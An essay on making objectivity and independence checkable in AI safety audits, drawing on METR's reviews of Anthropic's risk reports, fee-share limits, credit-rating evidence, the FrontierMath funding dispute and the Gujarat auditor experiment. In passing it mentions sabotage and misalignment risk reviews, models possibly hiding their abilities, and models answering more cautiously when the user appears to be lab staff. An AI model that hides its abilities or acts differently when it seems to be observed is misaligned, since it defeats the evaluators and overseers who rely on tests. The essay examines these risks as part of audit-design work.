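# Making objectivity and assessor independence operational in AI safety audits

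## What objectivity means in a safety assessment, and when a criterion is operational

In an AI safety audit, a person or organisation (the assessor) examines an AI developer's claims or practices against stated criteria and reports a conclusion that other people can rely on. Customers, insurers, regulators and the public usually cannot repeat the assessor's work, because developers keep much of the evidence secret. They have to judge the verdict by how the assessor reached it and what the assessor stood to gain. Objectivity usually refers to a sound way of reaching a verdict, and independence to freedom from ties to the developer that could bias the verdict. Both words are easy to write into a contract or statute, but making them operational means replacing them with conditions that somebody can check.

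A disagreement from the autumn of 2026 shows why that is hard. In August Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a Risk Report with a section on the risks of AI systems taking over research and development. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company acknowledged that AI had made its internal research significantly faster but did not yet believe it had doubled the pace. METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable AI models, then read a private version of the report and a large amount of other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the company had by then crossed its own early warning threshold.

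Both sides may have been careful and honest. METR had some months of hindsight, and the evidence was unclear. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential material as having "multiple plausible interpretations" and reports significant uncertainty among researchers at both organisations. Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judging from the public version alone that Anthropic had already passed its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". That same week, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

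None of these readers was clearly the most objective. Anthropic's staff had seen the most evidence but worked for the company being assessed. METR was outside the company but had agreed to let Anthropic redact confidential information. Cotra reasoned from public material, but she works at METR alongside the people whose findings she was interpreting.

### Parties, evaluations and audits

A first party is a developer that assesses itself, as Anthropic's own risk team does. A second party is a customer with a stake in the result, such as a bank that tests a model before buying it. A third party is neither. More than one kind of assessor can assess the same document. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which analyzes the danger from misaligned models, was released with a review by Anthropic colleagues and another by METR.

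*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four terms. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or the organisation that runs it. Assessment covers either or both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards. So a test of whether a model can write working exploit code is an evaluation, and it becomes part of an audit once the assessor compares the result with a criterion and takes responsibility for a conclusion. Usage in policy debates is looser. For example, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy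 group, uses "third-party AI assessment" for all of these activities.

Third-party status describes an assessor's position relative to the company and does little by itself to establish objectivity. Brundage and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's systems by the end of 2025. The two companies were competitors, and neither was the other's customer. Some companies also describe their internal audit departments as independent because they are separate from the product teams. Brundage and colleagues do not accept this as the kind of independence that gives outsiders credible assurance.

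### Independence in fact and in appearance

An assessor is independent in fact when its ties to the developer do not sway its judgement, and independent in appearance when an informed outsider would see no ties likely to sway it. A surveyor whose brother is selling the house may write an honest report, but a sensible buyer would still hire someone else. The family tie is a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, professional or personal stake that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does.

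An AI assessor's independence in fact can also differ from its independence in appearance. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the rules that bind accountants. This is a serious concern about appearance, but there is some evidence that METR is independent in fact. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's earlier report, from February, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers criticised the sample size, framing and coarse answer options of a survey Anthropic had relied on, and wrote that they would probably have disagreed with the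 report on its evidence alone. They accepted that the risk was very low only because of other evidence that had since emerged.

A captured assessor would be unlikely to publish that. Still, the inference is weaker than it looks, because nobody can see the harsher review that someone outside the field might have written. The contract terms add to the doubt. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. They also state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The veto may have had no effect, but a reader who sees only published reviews can't tell.

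Rules about independence therefore mostly regulate appearance. Nobody can inspect an assessor's motives, so the rules rely on shareholdings, contracts and former jobs, which leave records. Such rules also exclude people who would have judged honestly, which is a real problem in a field this small. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding every expert with equity in a frontier developer could leave too few qualified auditors.

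### Senses of objectivity

An assessor with no ties to anyone can still reason badly. Philosophers of science study what good reasoning looks like, and the most useful account for present purposes is Heather Douglas's *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (2013, first published in 2004). Douglas says that all uses of the word "objectivity" share the force of "I endorse this and you should too". She then asks what a person could examine before accepting the endorsement, and identifies eight senses of objectivity. Each is "operationally accessible", meaning that people have some way to tell in practice whether it applies, and each comes in degrees.

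Two of the eight kinds of objectivity concern evidence more than the people who weigh it. A result has manipulable objectivity when people can reliably use it as a tool for doing something else, as microscopists do with electrons. It has convergent objectivity when separate methods keep producing it. METR's agreement with the February report was somewhat convergent, because its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports of automated research supported the same conclusion. Douglas adds that convergence is weaker evidence when the methods are less independent, because one hidden fault can affect them all. In AI testing, a model's response to the tester's apparent identity could be such a fault. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes experiments by the non-profit lab Transluce in which researchers kept the task fixed and varied the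 identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Several tests run by recognisable AI lab staff could therefore agree with one another and all be slightly wrong.

The remaining senses directly concern the assessor. Detached objectivity means not letting values take the place of evidence. Wanting a model to be safe, or dangerous, is no reason to believe that it is. An assessor who hopes for another contract and one who hopes to see the industry slowed down are both at risk of making this mistake.

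Value-free objectivity goes much further and excludes values from the reasoning altogether. Douglas thinks people should give this sense up. Investigators have to decide which errors are worse. That decision depends on values, and pretending otherwise hides it from anyone who might want to challenge it. For example, if assessors declare an early warning threshold crossed too soon, the developer may spend months on unnecessary precautions, and if they declare it crossed too late, the threshold has failed to give early warning. Two assessors with no stake in the matter can read the same charts and still differ because they fear different mistakes. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk, meaning that how much evidence one should require depends on how bad each error would be. Douglas separates both of these senses from value-neutral objectivity, which means taking a balanced position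 among the values that reasonable people hold. She considers it an asset in many policy disputes but a mistake where one end of the range is indefensible, as with racist values.

A process is procedurally objective if it yields the same outcome whoever carries it out. Examples are a multiple-choice exam with an answer key and a benchmark that a computer scores. This is attractive for auditing because the result does not depend on the assessor's temperament. It still depends on the values of whoever chose the questions and the pass mark, and a rigid rule can oblige assessors to ignore evidence they would otherwise have thought relevant. If the developer wrote the procedure, an assessor can follow it exactly and still produce an overly favorable assessment.

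Douglas uses the term "concordant objectivity" for agreement between observers. Testing for it means asking competent people separately what they see, without any discussion, and checking whether they agree. Agreement means more when no procedure forced it. It protects against one person's quirks but not against a blind spot that everyone in the group shares.

Interactive objectivity requires the participants to argue. Douglas draws on Helen Longino, whose *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) attributes the objectivity of science to its social character. Longino holds that a method of inquiry is objective "to the degree that it permits transformative criticism", meaning criticism that can change what the community believes. She names four conditions: recognised avenues for criticism, shared standards for argument, a community that responds to criticism, and an equal distribution of intellectual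 authority.

The exchanges between Anthropic and METR only partly meet these conditions. METR's published reviews provide an avenue for criticism. There was also some response to criticism, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its February report along the lines they had discussed. Shared standards are limited. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Equal authority is even more limited. In the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so critics outside the two organisations cannot argue about it.

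Another difficulty would remain even with better contracts. A productive argument needs participants who are competent and who differ from one another, but Douglas points out that strict tests of competence tend to produce a group of like-minded people, whose agreement may reflect a common bias. This could plausibly happen with assessors who trained in the same few labs and share an office building.

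Douglas argues that none of the eight senses reduces to another. She counts 42 possible reductions between senses that concern different kinds of process, and examines the tempting ones. Detachment, for example, does not guarantee a correct result, because people with no stake in the outcome still make simple errors in recording information. METR found such an error in Anthropic's February survey, where Anthropic's summary of the answers had counted one missing response as negative. Good faith does not prevent such errors, but a second reader with access to the data can catch them. Conversely, an assessor who strongly wants one result may still produce a sound benchmark score, because that wish cannot affect the scoring.

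Rules for AI assessment can address the assessor's values, its independence from the developer, or the interests of the people who supply judgements for the assessment, such as raters, outside experts and staff who answer surveys. Rules about values are meant to secure detachment, or neutrality between reasonable views. Independence helps detachment indirectly, by removing reasons to want a particular answer. It helps openness to criticism more directly, since an assessor who needs the developer's permission to publish can't argue on equal terms. The interests of raters and experts matter most when objectivity means agreement between observers, because ten experts who all own shares in one developer may agree for reasons unrelated to its model. A fixed procedure limits all these influences during the assessment but gives more influence to whoever designed it.

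### When a criterion is operational

Douglas asks only that people have some way to tell whether a sense of objectivity applies. A rule that binds an assessor must also be checked by a particular person and enforced. A criterion is therefore operational when it has four parts: an observable fact, a rule or threshold, someone able to check it, and a consequence for failing it.

| | "The assessor shall be impartial" | "No more than 15% of fees from one client" |
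|---|---|---|
| Observable fact | None; impartiality is a state of mind | Fees from each client over a year |
| Rule or threshold | None; no stated degree of bias is a breach | 15% of the total |
| Someone able to check | Nobody, short of knowing the right verdict already | Anyone with access to the assessor's accounts |
| Consequence | Possible on paper, with nothing to trigger it | Loss of the client or of accreditation, if the rule provides for it |

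Whether the fee rule is operational depends on who can inspect the assessor's accounts. If only the assessor sees them, everyone else has to trust that it follows the rule. The rule becomes operational once an outside accountant or an accreditation body (a separate organisation that formally recognises assessors as competent and impartial) may inspect the accounts and has the power to act on what it finds.

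Brundage and colleagues report that other professions typically set the threshold for fees from one client at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual total, but they doubt that either figure suits frontier AI, which has few potential clients. Their doubt is justified, because a firm needs at least seven clients to keep each at or below 15%, and at least ten to keep each at or below 10%. A firm whose only clients are four frontier developers paying equal fees would draw 25% of its fees from each. It would have to take on other work to comply, or the threshold would have to be higher.

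A rule can set a precise number for something nobody can measure directly, as Anthropic's acceleration threshold does. According to Cotra, the company crosses the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and when the change is plausibly due to AI doing research and not to more computing power or other inputs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate as roughly double the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold lies well inside that range, and the word "plausibly" leaves further room for disagreement. This largely explains how capable readers of overlapping evidence reached different verdicts, without assuming that any of them was biased.

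The sentence about impartiality also has some value. Douglas allows that outsiders can judge a person's detachment by examining the reasoning. Part of impartiality would become checkable if assessors had to write down the reasons for each conclusion and show the full version to a named body. Anthropic's description of independence is somewhere between the two rules in the table. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The equity condition can be checked as written, since any holding breaks it, but dependence can't be checked until someone specifies how to measure it.

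An assessor can also meet an operational criterion without being independent. One who satisfies the fee rule might still depend on a single developer for access, or for friends. Cotra has a broader worry, that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature while companies make no standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. She seems right about verdicts on the models. The objection has less force against rules about assessors, because fees and shares can already be counted, whatever the state of the science. But those rules can only remove some reasons for distrust, and assessors would still lack a method for judging the models.

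### Who assesses frontier developers in late 2026

METR is the most prominent third party. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents inside frontier companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. In August, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Since October, it has carried out an embedded assessment at Anthropic, with employee-like access to the company's systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team has six people. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, and with the consultancy Accenture. It is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

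Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have also tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety issues that developers then fixed. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors, has issued AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions of access, independence and transparency for third-party evaluations. Legislators and companies are considering quite different arrangements. CDT lists proposals for private verification organisations that certify models, a single testing body, and a government office that approves systems before release.

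Access as deep as METR's is rare. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. Participation was voluntary, and a handful of developers accounted for most of it. Contracts were confidential and negotiated individually. Evaluators relied on the developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

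## Who pays and who chooses the assessor

A developer that pays for its own audit can bias the report without offering a bribe. Suppose it needs an outside assessment before it releases a model. It asks three firms how they would approach the work and hires the one whose plan seems most sensible, which will often be a plan that is unlikely to delay the release. All three firms may be honest, but they differ in how much evidence of danger they want before they raise an alarm, and the developer's choice favours those that want more. The same thing happens when companies buy credit ratings, where economists call it rating shopping. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, point out that a company can approach several rating agencies and do business with the most favourable one, so that honest mistakes leave published ratings too high.

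A firm that wants another contract from the same client has reason to word its report in the client's favour, and much of an assessor's report depends on wording. "We could not rule out that the model hides its abilities" and "we found no evidence that the model hides its abilities" may both be true of the same tests, but the client will prefer the second. An assessor who makes twenty such choices in the client's favour has written a misleading report, possibly without noticing.

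Consulting adds to the pressure, because a firm that audits a developer's safeguards and also sells advice on building them can lose both kinds of work over one harsh finding. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which writes an international ethics code for the profession, addresses this problem in its *Revisions to the Fee-Related Provisions of the Code*. Under the code, a large proportion of income from other services may increase the threat to an auditor's independence. The code also prohibits firms from letting those services influence the audit fee, which makes it harder to sell a cheap audit to win better-paid consulting.

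Payment that depends on the result is the most direct link between money and findings, and it is easy to forbid. AEF-1 forbids it, as IESBA's code does for financial audits. Brundage and colleagues don't think this is enough, because an assessor may still believe that future work or access depends on favourable findings. Access matters even to an assessor that charges nothing. A non-profit that studies frontier models needs access to the next one before release, and its staff, publications and reputation depend on that access. Developers take part voluntarily, so they can end the relationship without giving a reason.

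### When softening a report pays

A simple model shows how these pressures combine. Let p be the added chance of losing the client after an adverse finding, and V the value of the future work at stake. An honest adverse report then costs the assessor p × V on average. Let d be the chance that somebody detects a softened report, and L the assessor's loss if that happens, including lost clients, legal costs and damage to its name. Softening the report pays when

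p × V > d × L.

Suppose that p is 0.3, V is $5 million and L is $20 million. Honesty costs the assessor an expected 0.3 × $5 million = $1.5 million. If d is 0.05, softening the report costs an expected 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million, which is $500,000 less than honesty. If d is 0.10, the expected cost of softening rises to $2 million, which is $500,000 more than honesty. The two expected costs are equal at d = 0.075. These numbers are invented, but they show that a modest change in the chance of detection can reverse the incentive.

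If the assessor also hopes for $3 million of consulting work from the same client, V rises to $8 million and the expected cost of honesty to $2.4 million. A 10% chance of detection is then no longer enough to deter the assessor from softening its findings. The chance would have to exceed 12%.

The assessor's size also matters, because a small firm with $3 million in assets can't lose $20 million, whatever a court decides. With p and V at their original values, the chance of detection would have to exceed 50% before honesty became more profitable for such a firm. Detection is hardest where the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration threshold, because a reviewer can't easily show that a generous reading of unclear data was dishonest. Redactions make this even harder to show.

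The model leaves out conscience, which keeps many people honest even when they would gain by softening their findings. It also leaves out self-deception, which can make people drift towards the answer that suits them without ever doing the calculation. It doesn't cover shopping for a lenient assessor, which removes the developer's need to threaten one. Harm to the public enters only through L, and only if someone makes the assessor pay for it.

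### Evidence from credit ratings

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Two of the largest, Moody's and S&P, once charged the investors who used the ratings. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

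The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category. It occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. Since Moody's served as the benchmark, a general improvement in the bond market can't explain the change. This is good evidence that the source of payment affected the ratings, but a higher rating is not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default after they began charging issuers, and interprets the higher ratings as a sign of better information. Companies may have cooperated more with an agency they were paying, or the fees may have funded better analysis. An AI developer could likewise be more open with an assessor it had hired. Having someone else hire and pay the assessor could therefore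 remove a bias but also leave the assessor with less information.

Herpfer and Maturana found evidence that is harder to explain this way. They studied loans whose interest rate rises when an agency lowers the borrower's credit rating, so a downgrade costs the agency's client a known amount. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade each quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a drop of about 26% relative to the average rate. The effect was stronger for potentially more profitable clients, which corresponds to a larger V in the model. It also appeared after a collapse in commodity prices, when the affected borrowers could hardly have hidden their difficulties.

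Legal penalties did little to change this. S&P and Moody's both settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities and renewed their commitments to quality. Herpfer and Maturana found that the pattern did not weaken afterwards and remained largely stable from 2001 to 2016. A large penalty raises L, but it may deter little if nobody expects investigators to look into one late downgrade on an ordinary loan.

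Their results also suggest that disclosure is a limited remedy. The banks that made the loans seem to have understood the conflict, since they charged higher interest where it was greater. They were also more likely to sell those loans, and the later buyers did not demand the same compensation. Most readers of an AI audit are probably more like the later buyers. Telling them that the developer paid for the report is worthwhile, but few will know how much less to trust it.

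### The FrontierMath dispute

A dispute over an AI mathematics test showed how a funder can gain influence through a contract without anyone reporting a false result. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI, a research institute, uses to test AI models. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, when no other model had scored more than about 2%. Epoch AI publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark the same day. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, then complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this support.

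Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was preparing to hold back. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's role. It asked before the benchmark's launch in November 2024 and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an unnamed AI company was sponsoring the work, but it told only some of them.

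Replying to the post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called this a mistake and said the institute should have negotiated harder. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. One contributor doubted that anyone could check such a promise, even a written one. Other commenters pointed out that a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by trying many versions of a model and keeping whatever raises the score. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's result was legitimate, but said the institute could not vouch for the result until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had never seen.

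Later results give no sign that Epoch AI favoured its funder. It tested the public version of o3 itself and published a lower score than OpenAI had. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI's figure had probably come from a version that used more computing power. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* then reported results on a harder set of 48 problems, of which OpenAI had access to 28. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight at least once over two runs, three of the 28 that OpenAI could see and five of the 20 that it could not. If OpenAI's access had inflated the score, one would expect a higher success rate on the problems it could see, although eight solved problems are too few to be sure.

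OpenAI's money bought it ownership of the test, early access to most of the answers, and control over when the public learned of the arrangement. A workable rule would require an assessor to name its funder and state what the funder can see, both before contributors start work and beside every published score. Anyone could check compliance by comparing dates. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now discloses both facts. The same page records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, a quality-control failure that no rule about funding would have prevented.

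### Limits on fees from one client

Epoch AI did not say how much OpenAI had paid. One commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million. Such a sum would make an organisation more dependent on its funder if it had little other income, which is why professional rules on fees are usually based on a fee's share of total income.

The 10% and 15% benchmarks that Brundage and colleagues discuss have counterparts in accounting rules. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), deems a firm economically dependent on a listed or public interest client that supplies 10% of its fees. IESBA uses 15% for public interest clients. After two consecutive years above 15%, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues its opinion. After five consecutive years, it must resign unless a regulator or professional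 body agrees that keeping it on is in the public interest. A lack of other firms able to do the work can justify this exception. For other clients, IESBA's threshold is 30% over five years.

To keep each client's share of fees within a 10% limit, an assessor needs at least ten clients, and a 15% limit requires at least seven. There are barely enough frontier developers to supply those numbers. Unequal fees make the limits harder to meet, because the largest client's share is then above the average. Brundage and colleagues discuss six Western companies by name: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI. An assessor that worked only for these six would draw an average of about 17% of its fees from each. Chinese developers would bring the total closer to ten or past it, but Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of Chinese systems before release, and laws on both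 sides may block foreign assessors. Other work can lower each frontier client's share, as this calculation shows for frontier clients that each pay $1 million a year.

| Frontier clients | Share from each, with no other work | Other income needed to reach 15% | Other income needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | $3.7m | $7m |
| 4 | 25% | $2.7m | $6m |
| 6 | 17% | $0.7m | $4m |
| 7 | 14% | None | $3m |
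| 10 | 10% | None | None |

Brundage and colleagues also want a large and varied pool of assessors, which would make it harder to meet a low limit on the share of an assessor's fees that comes from one client. More competition would leave each assessor with fewer clients and more dependent on each one. If three specialist firms divided the six Western developers equally, each firm would have two clients and draw half its fees from each.

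A large consultancy could take on a frontier developer as a client and stay far below the 10% limit, even if the partner in charge earned most of their income from that contract. IESBA therefore treats reliance on one client for a large share of a partner's or an office's revenue as a separate threat, and the FRC applies its percentages to the part of the firm that determines the partner's profit share. A fee limit for AI safety audits would need a similar provision. Otherwise, it would favour large general firms over small specialist ones without making the people who write the reports any more independent.

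For now, a threshold in AI would probably work better as a trigger for outside review than as a ban. An assessor above 15% could keep its client if a competent outsider read the full report before publication. That would raise d even where V can't be lowered because there are too few clients. The exception for a lack of alternatives would need careful limits, since it could apply nearly all the time in frontier AI.

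### The Gujarat experiment

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a more thorough reform. The state required certain industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial with the regulator that covered 473 plants. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants (a "back-check"). In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

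Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that they weren't measuring honestly. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant. The difference also held for auditors who worked under both systems at once, so it can't have come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

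In terms of the model, random assignment brought p close to zero, because a plant could no longer punish an auditor by hiring another. Central payment gave the plant less control over the fee, and the back-checks raised d. The bonus for accuracy gave auditors a positive reason to measure well, and the fixed fee may have helped by covering the cost of doing so. But the plants in the reformed group received these changes as a package, with the bonus added a year later. No group had random assignment without back-checks, or back-checks without central payment, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. The Gujarat results therefore don't prove that random assignment works by itself, or that an independent payer is enough.

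Some of the conditions in Gujarat have no close counterpart in AI. An engineer can measure a chimney's particulate emissions again and compare the result with the legal limit. A similar back-check seems quite feasible for parts of an AI audit, since a second team could rerun a benchmark or check a sample of the assessor's calculations. But it could not check the conclusion that a model's risk of causing a catastrophe is low, because no instrument measures that risk.

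The auditors in Gujarat were also more or less interchangeable, but AI safety assessors specialise. SecureBio, for example, concentrates on biological risk, and Apollo Research on deception by models. A lottery over the whole field could assign a biological risk specialist to test for deception. A lottery within each specialism would avoid this, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred full-time staff specialise in assessing the safety of frontier AI, so some specialisms may have only one or two qualified organisations. Gujarat's plants also had a legal duty to submit audits, whereas a developer that takes part voluntarily can turn away an assessor it dislikes.

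### Other ways to pay for an assessment

Changing who pays the assessor removes one incentive but doesn't necessarily create a better one. Lucas (2023) makes this objection in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, responding to reformers who would simply stop companies from choosing and paying their rating agencies. CPA Australia, a professional body for accountants, told IESBA that independence can be threatened whoever pays the fee, including a regulator. Both are right that no source of money is neutral, but different sources are likely to bias assessors in different directions.

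With a pooled levy, every developer would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to its revenue, and the fund would pay the assessors. No single company's payment would depend on what an assessor found. This works only if developers also give up the choice of assessor, because otherwise an assessor could still lose work by being strict. An industry body that ran the fund might prefer assessors whom none of its members strongly disliked, which would favour the industry as a whole. An independent administrator would reduce that risk.

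Somebody also has to assign the assessors. A lottery picks at random, but whoever decides which firms may enter it will have preferences. An official who assigns assessors directly can match their skills to the job better than a lottery can. But assessors would then want to please the official, who might not welcome a harsh report on a model the same agency had already approved. If the regulator were under public attack for being too soft, assessors could instead feel pressure to be harsh.

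Brundage and colleagues think that insurers deserve particular attention, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses money. This incentive is real, but it covers only the losses the insurer would have to pay. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, an accident that does $500 million of damage costs the insurer as much as a catastrophe a thousand times larger. Its assessors would have good reason to study frequent, moderate claims and little reason to study rare disasters. An insurer could also want a pessimistic report to justify a higher premium, or a favorable one to keep a valuable customer.

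Assessors may be biased towards payers who use their results. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises preliminary evidence that ratings can lean towards the position of the investor who pays for them, although scrutiny by sophisticated investors reduced the bias. Similarly, a bank that had already built its services on an AI model might hope to hear that the model was safe. Customers, whom Brundage and colleagues also list as possible payers, are therefore less neutral than they first appear.

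Philanthropy already pays for much of the work, alongside fees from developers. A charitable donor has no model to sell and can support research that no client would buy. But AI safety donors tend to be worried about AI, so an assessor that repeatedly found little to worry about might expect its next grant to be harder to win. Other donors may have made their money in AI and still own part of the industry. A grant also leaves the developer in control of access, so an assessor could feel pressure from its donor to sound concerned and from the developer to sound reassuring, and these pressures won't necessarily cancel out.

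A government can fund assessments from taxes and, if the law allows, compel a company to give assessors access. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, according to Brundage and colleagues, making it larger than the main non-profit assessors. But a government that wants its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, or that buys AI for its armed forces, may be reluctant to publish bad news about those companies. Brundage and colleagues observe that national bodies often specialise in risks that match national priorities, so a risk that no ministry is responsible for could go unexamined.

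Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these arrangements over the others because there is little evidence, though they wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Their caution about who should pay is fair. The case for taking the choice of assessor away from the developer seems stronger, since a developer that makes the choice can shop for a lenient assessor, and assessors who hope for repeat work have much more reason to please it. A reasonable trial would combine a levy with assignment by an outside body, and pay a second team from a different source to repeat a sample of the tests. If the state paid one team and donors paid the other, the teams would be less likely to share a financial reason for making the same mistake.

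## Shareholdings, jobs and personal ties of the assessor's staff

An assessor can refuse a developer's money and still assign the audit to someone who owns the developer's shares, used to work there or is married to one of its directors. That person may have far more at stake than the assessor does. For example, a former employee with $1 million in the developer's shares would lose $100,000 if an honest but harsh report lowered the share price by 10%, even if the assessor lost nothing.

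### Shares in the developer

Under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) auditor-independence rule, an accounting firm is not independent if anyone on the audit team has a direct investment in the client, even a single share. The rule also covers investments by the team's superiors, other partners in the lead partner's office, and the spouses and dependants of all these people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a list of companies whose securities many of its staff, their spouses and their young children may not own.

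US rules for federally funded health research are more lenient about small holdings. Anivive's *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy* (2026), which restates them for the company's researchers, counts an interest in a publicly traded company as significant once the shares and the past year's income from it together exceed $5,000. For a private company, any equity counts. Many frontier AI developers are private, so any equity in them would be significant under these rules.

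Funds need separate treatment because almost anyone with a pension owns a little of the large technology companies. The SEC's rule exempts a stake of 5% or less in a diversified fund that holds the client's shares. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy Summary*, from a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, covers individual stocks but not index or mutual funds. The small sums involved justify these exemptions. Someone with $200,000 in an index fund that puts 5% into a developer's parent company has $10,000 in that company, and a 10% fall in its shares would cost them $1,000. This justification would not apply to a fund that held only AI companies.

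Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from holding direct equity in the developer, and would require them to disclose indirect holdings. Other members of the team could hold equity if they disclosed it. The paper allows this because many experts on frontier AI own such shares. Several of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they were helping to write a rule for their own employers, though that doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

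The concession works only if the lead auditor can judge what the rest of the team reports. If one member owns shares and is also the only person who understands the developer's monitoring system, the lead will probably accept that member's account of it. The findings will then depend on a shareholder's judgement, even though the lead who signs them owns no shares. Brundage and colleagues recognise a more extreme version, in which the lead is a "front" for a subcontractor who does all the work, and suggest that leads sign their findings. It would also help to require that no conclusion rest on the unreviewed work of someone who holds equity.

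Selling the shares would be simpler, but Brundage and colleagues point out that former employees of private companies struggle to do this at short notice. They may have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. Anthropic's planned stock-market listing would help its former staff, although companies that go public commonly bar insiders from selling for about six months. In the meantime, a former employee could stay off audits of their old employer or make a binding pledge to give the proceeds away. The pledge removes the personal gain, but a donor who cares about the charity receiving the money may still want the shares to do well.

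A staff member who owns shares in a rival of the audited company may gain from a harsh report. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) uses as its model a rule for American heart-disease guidelines, which covers ties to any company whose product competes with one under discussion. A panellist with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

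### Past and future jobs

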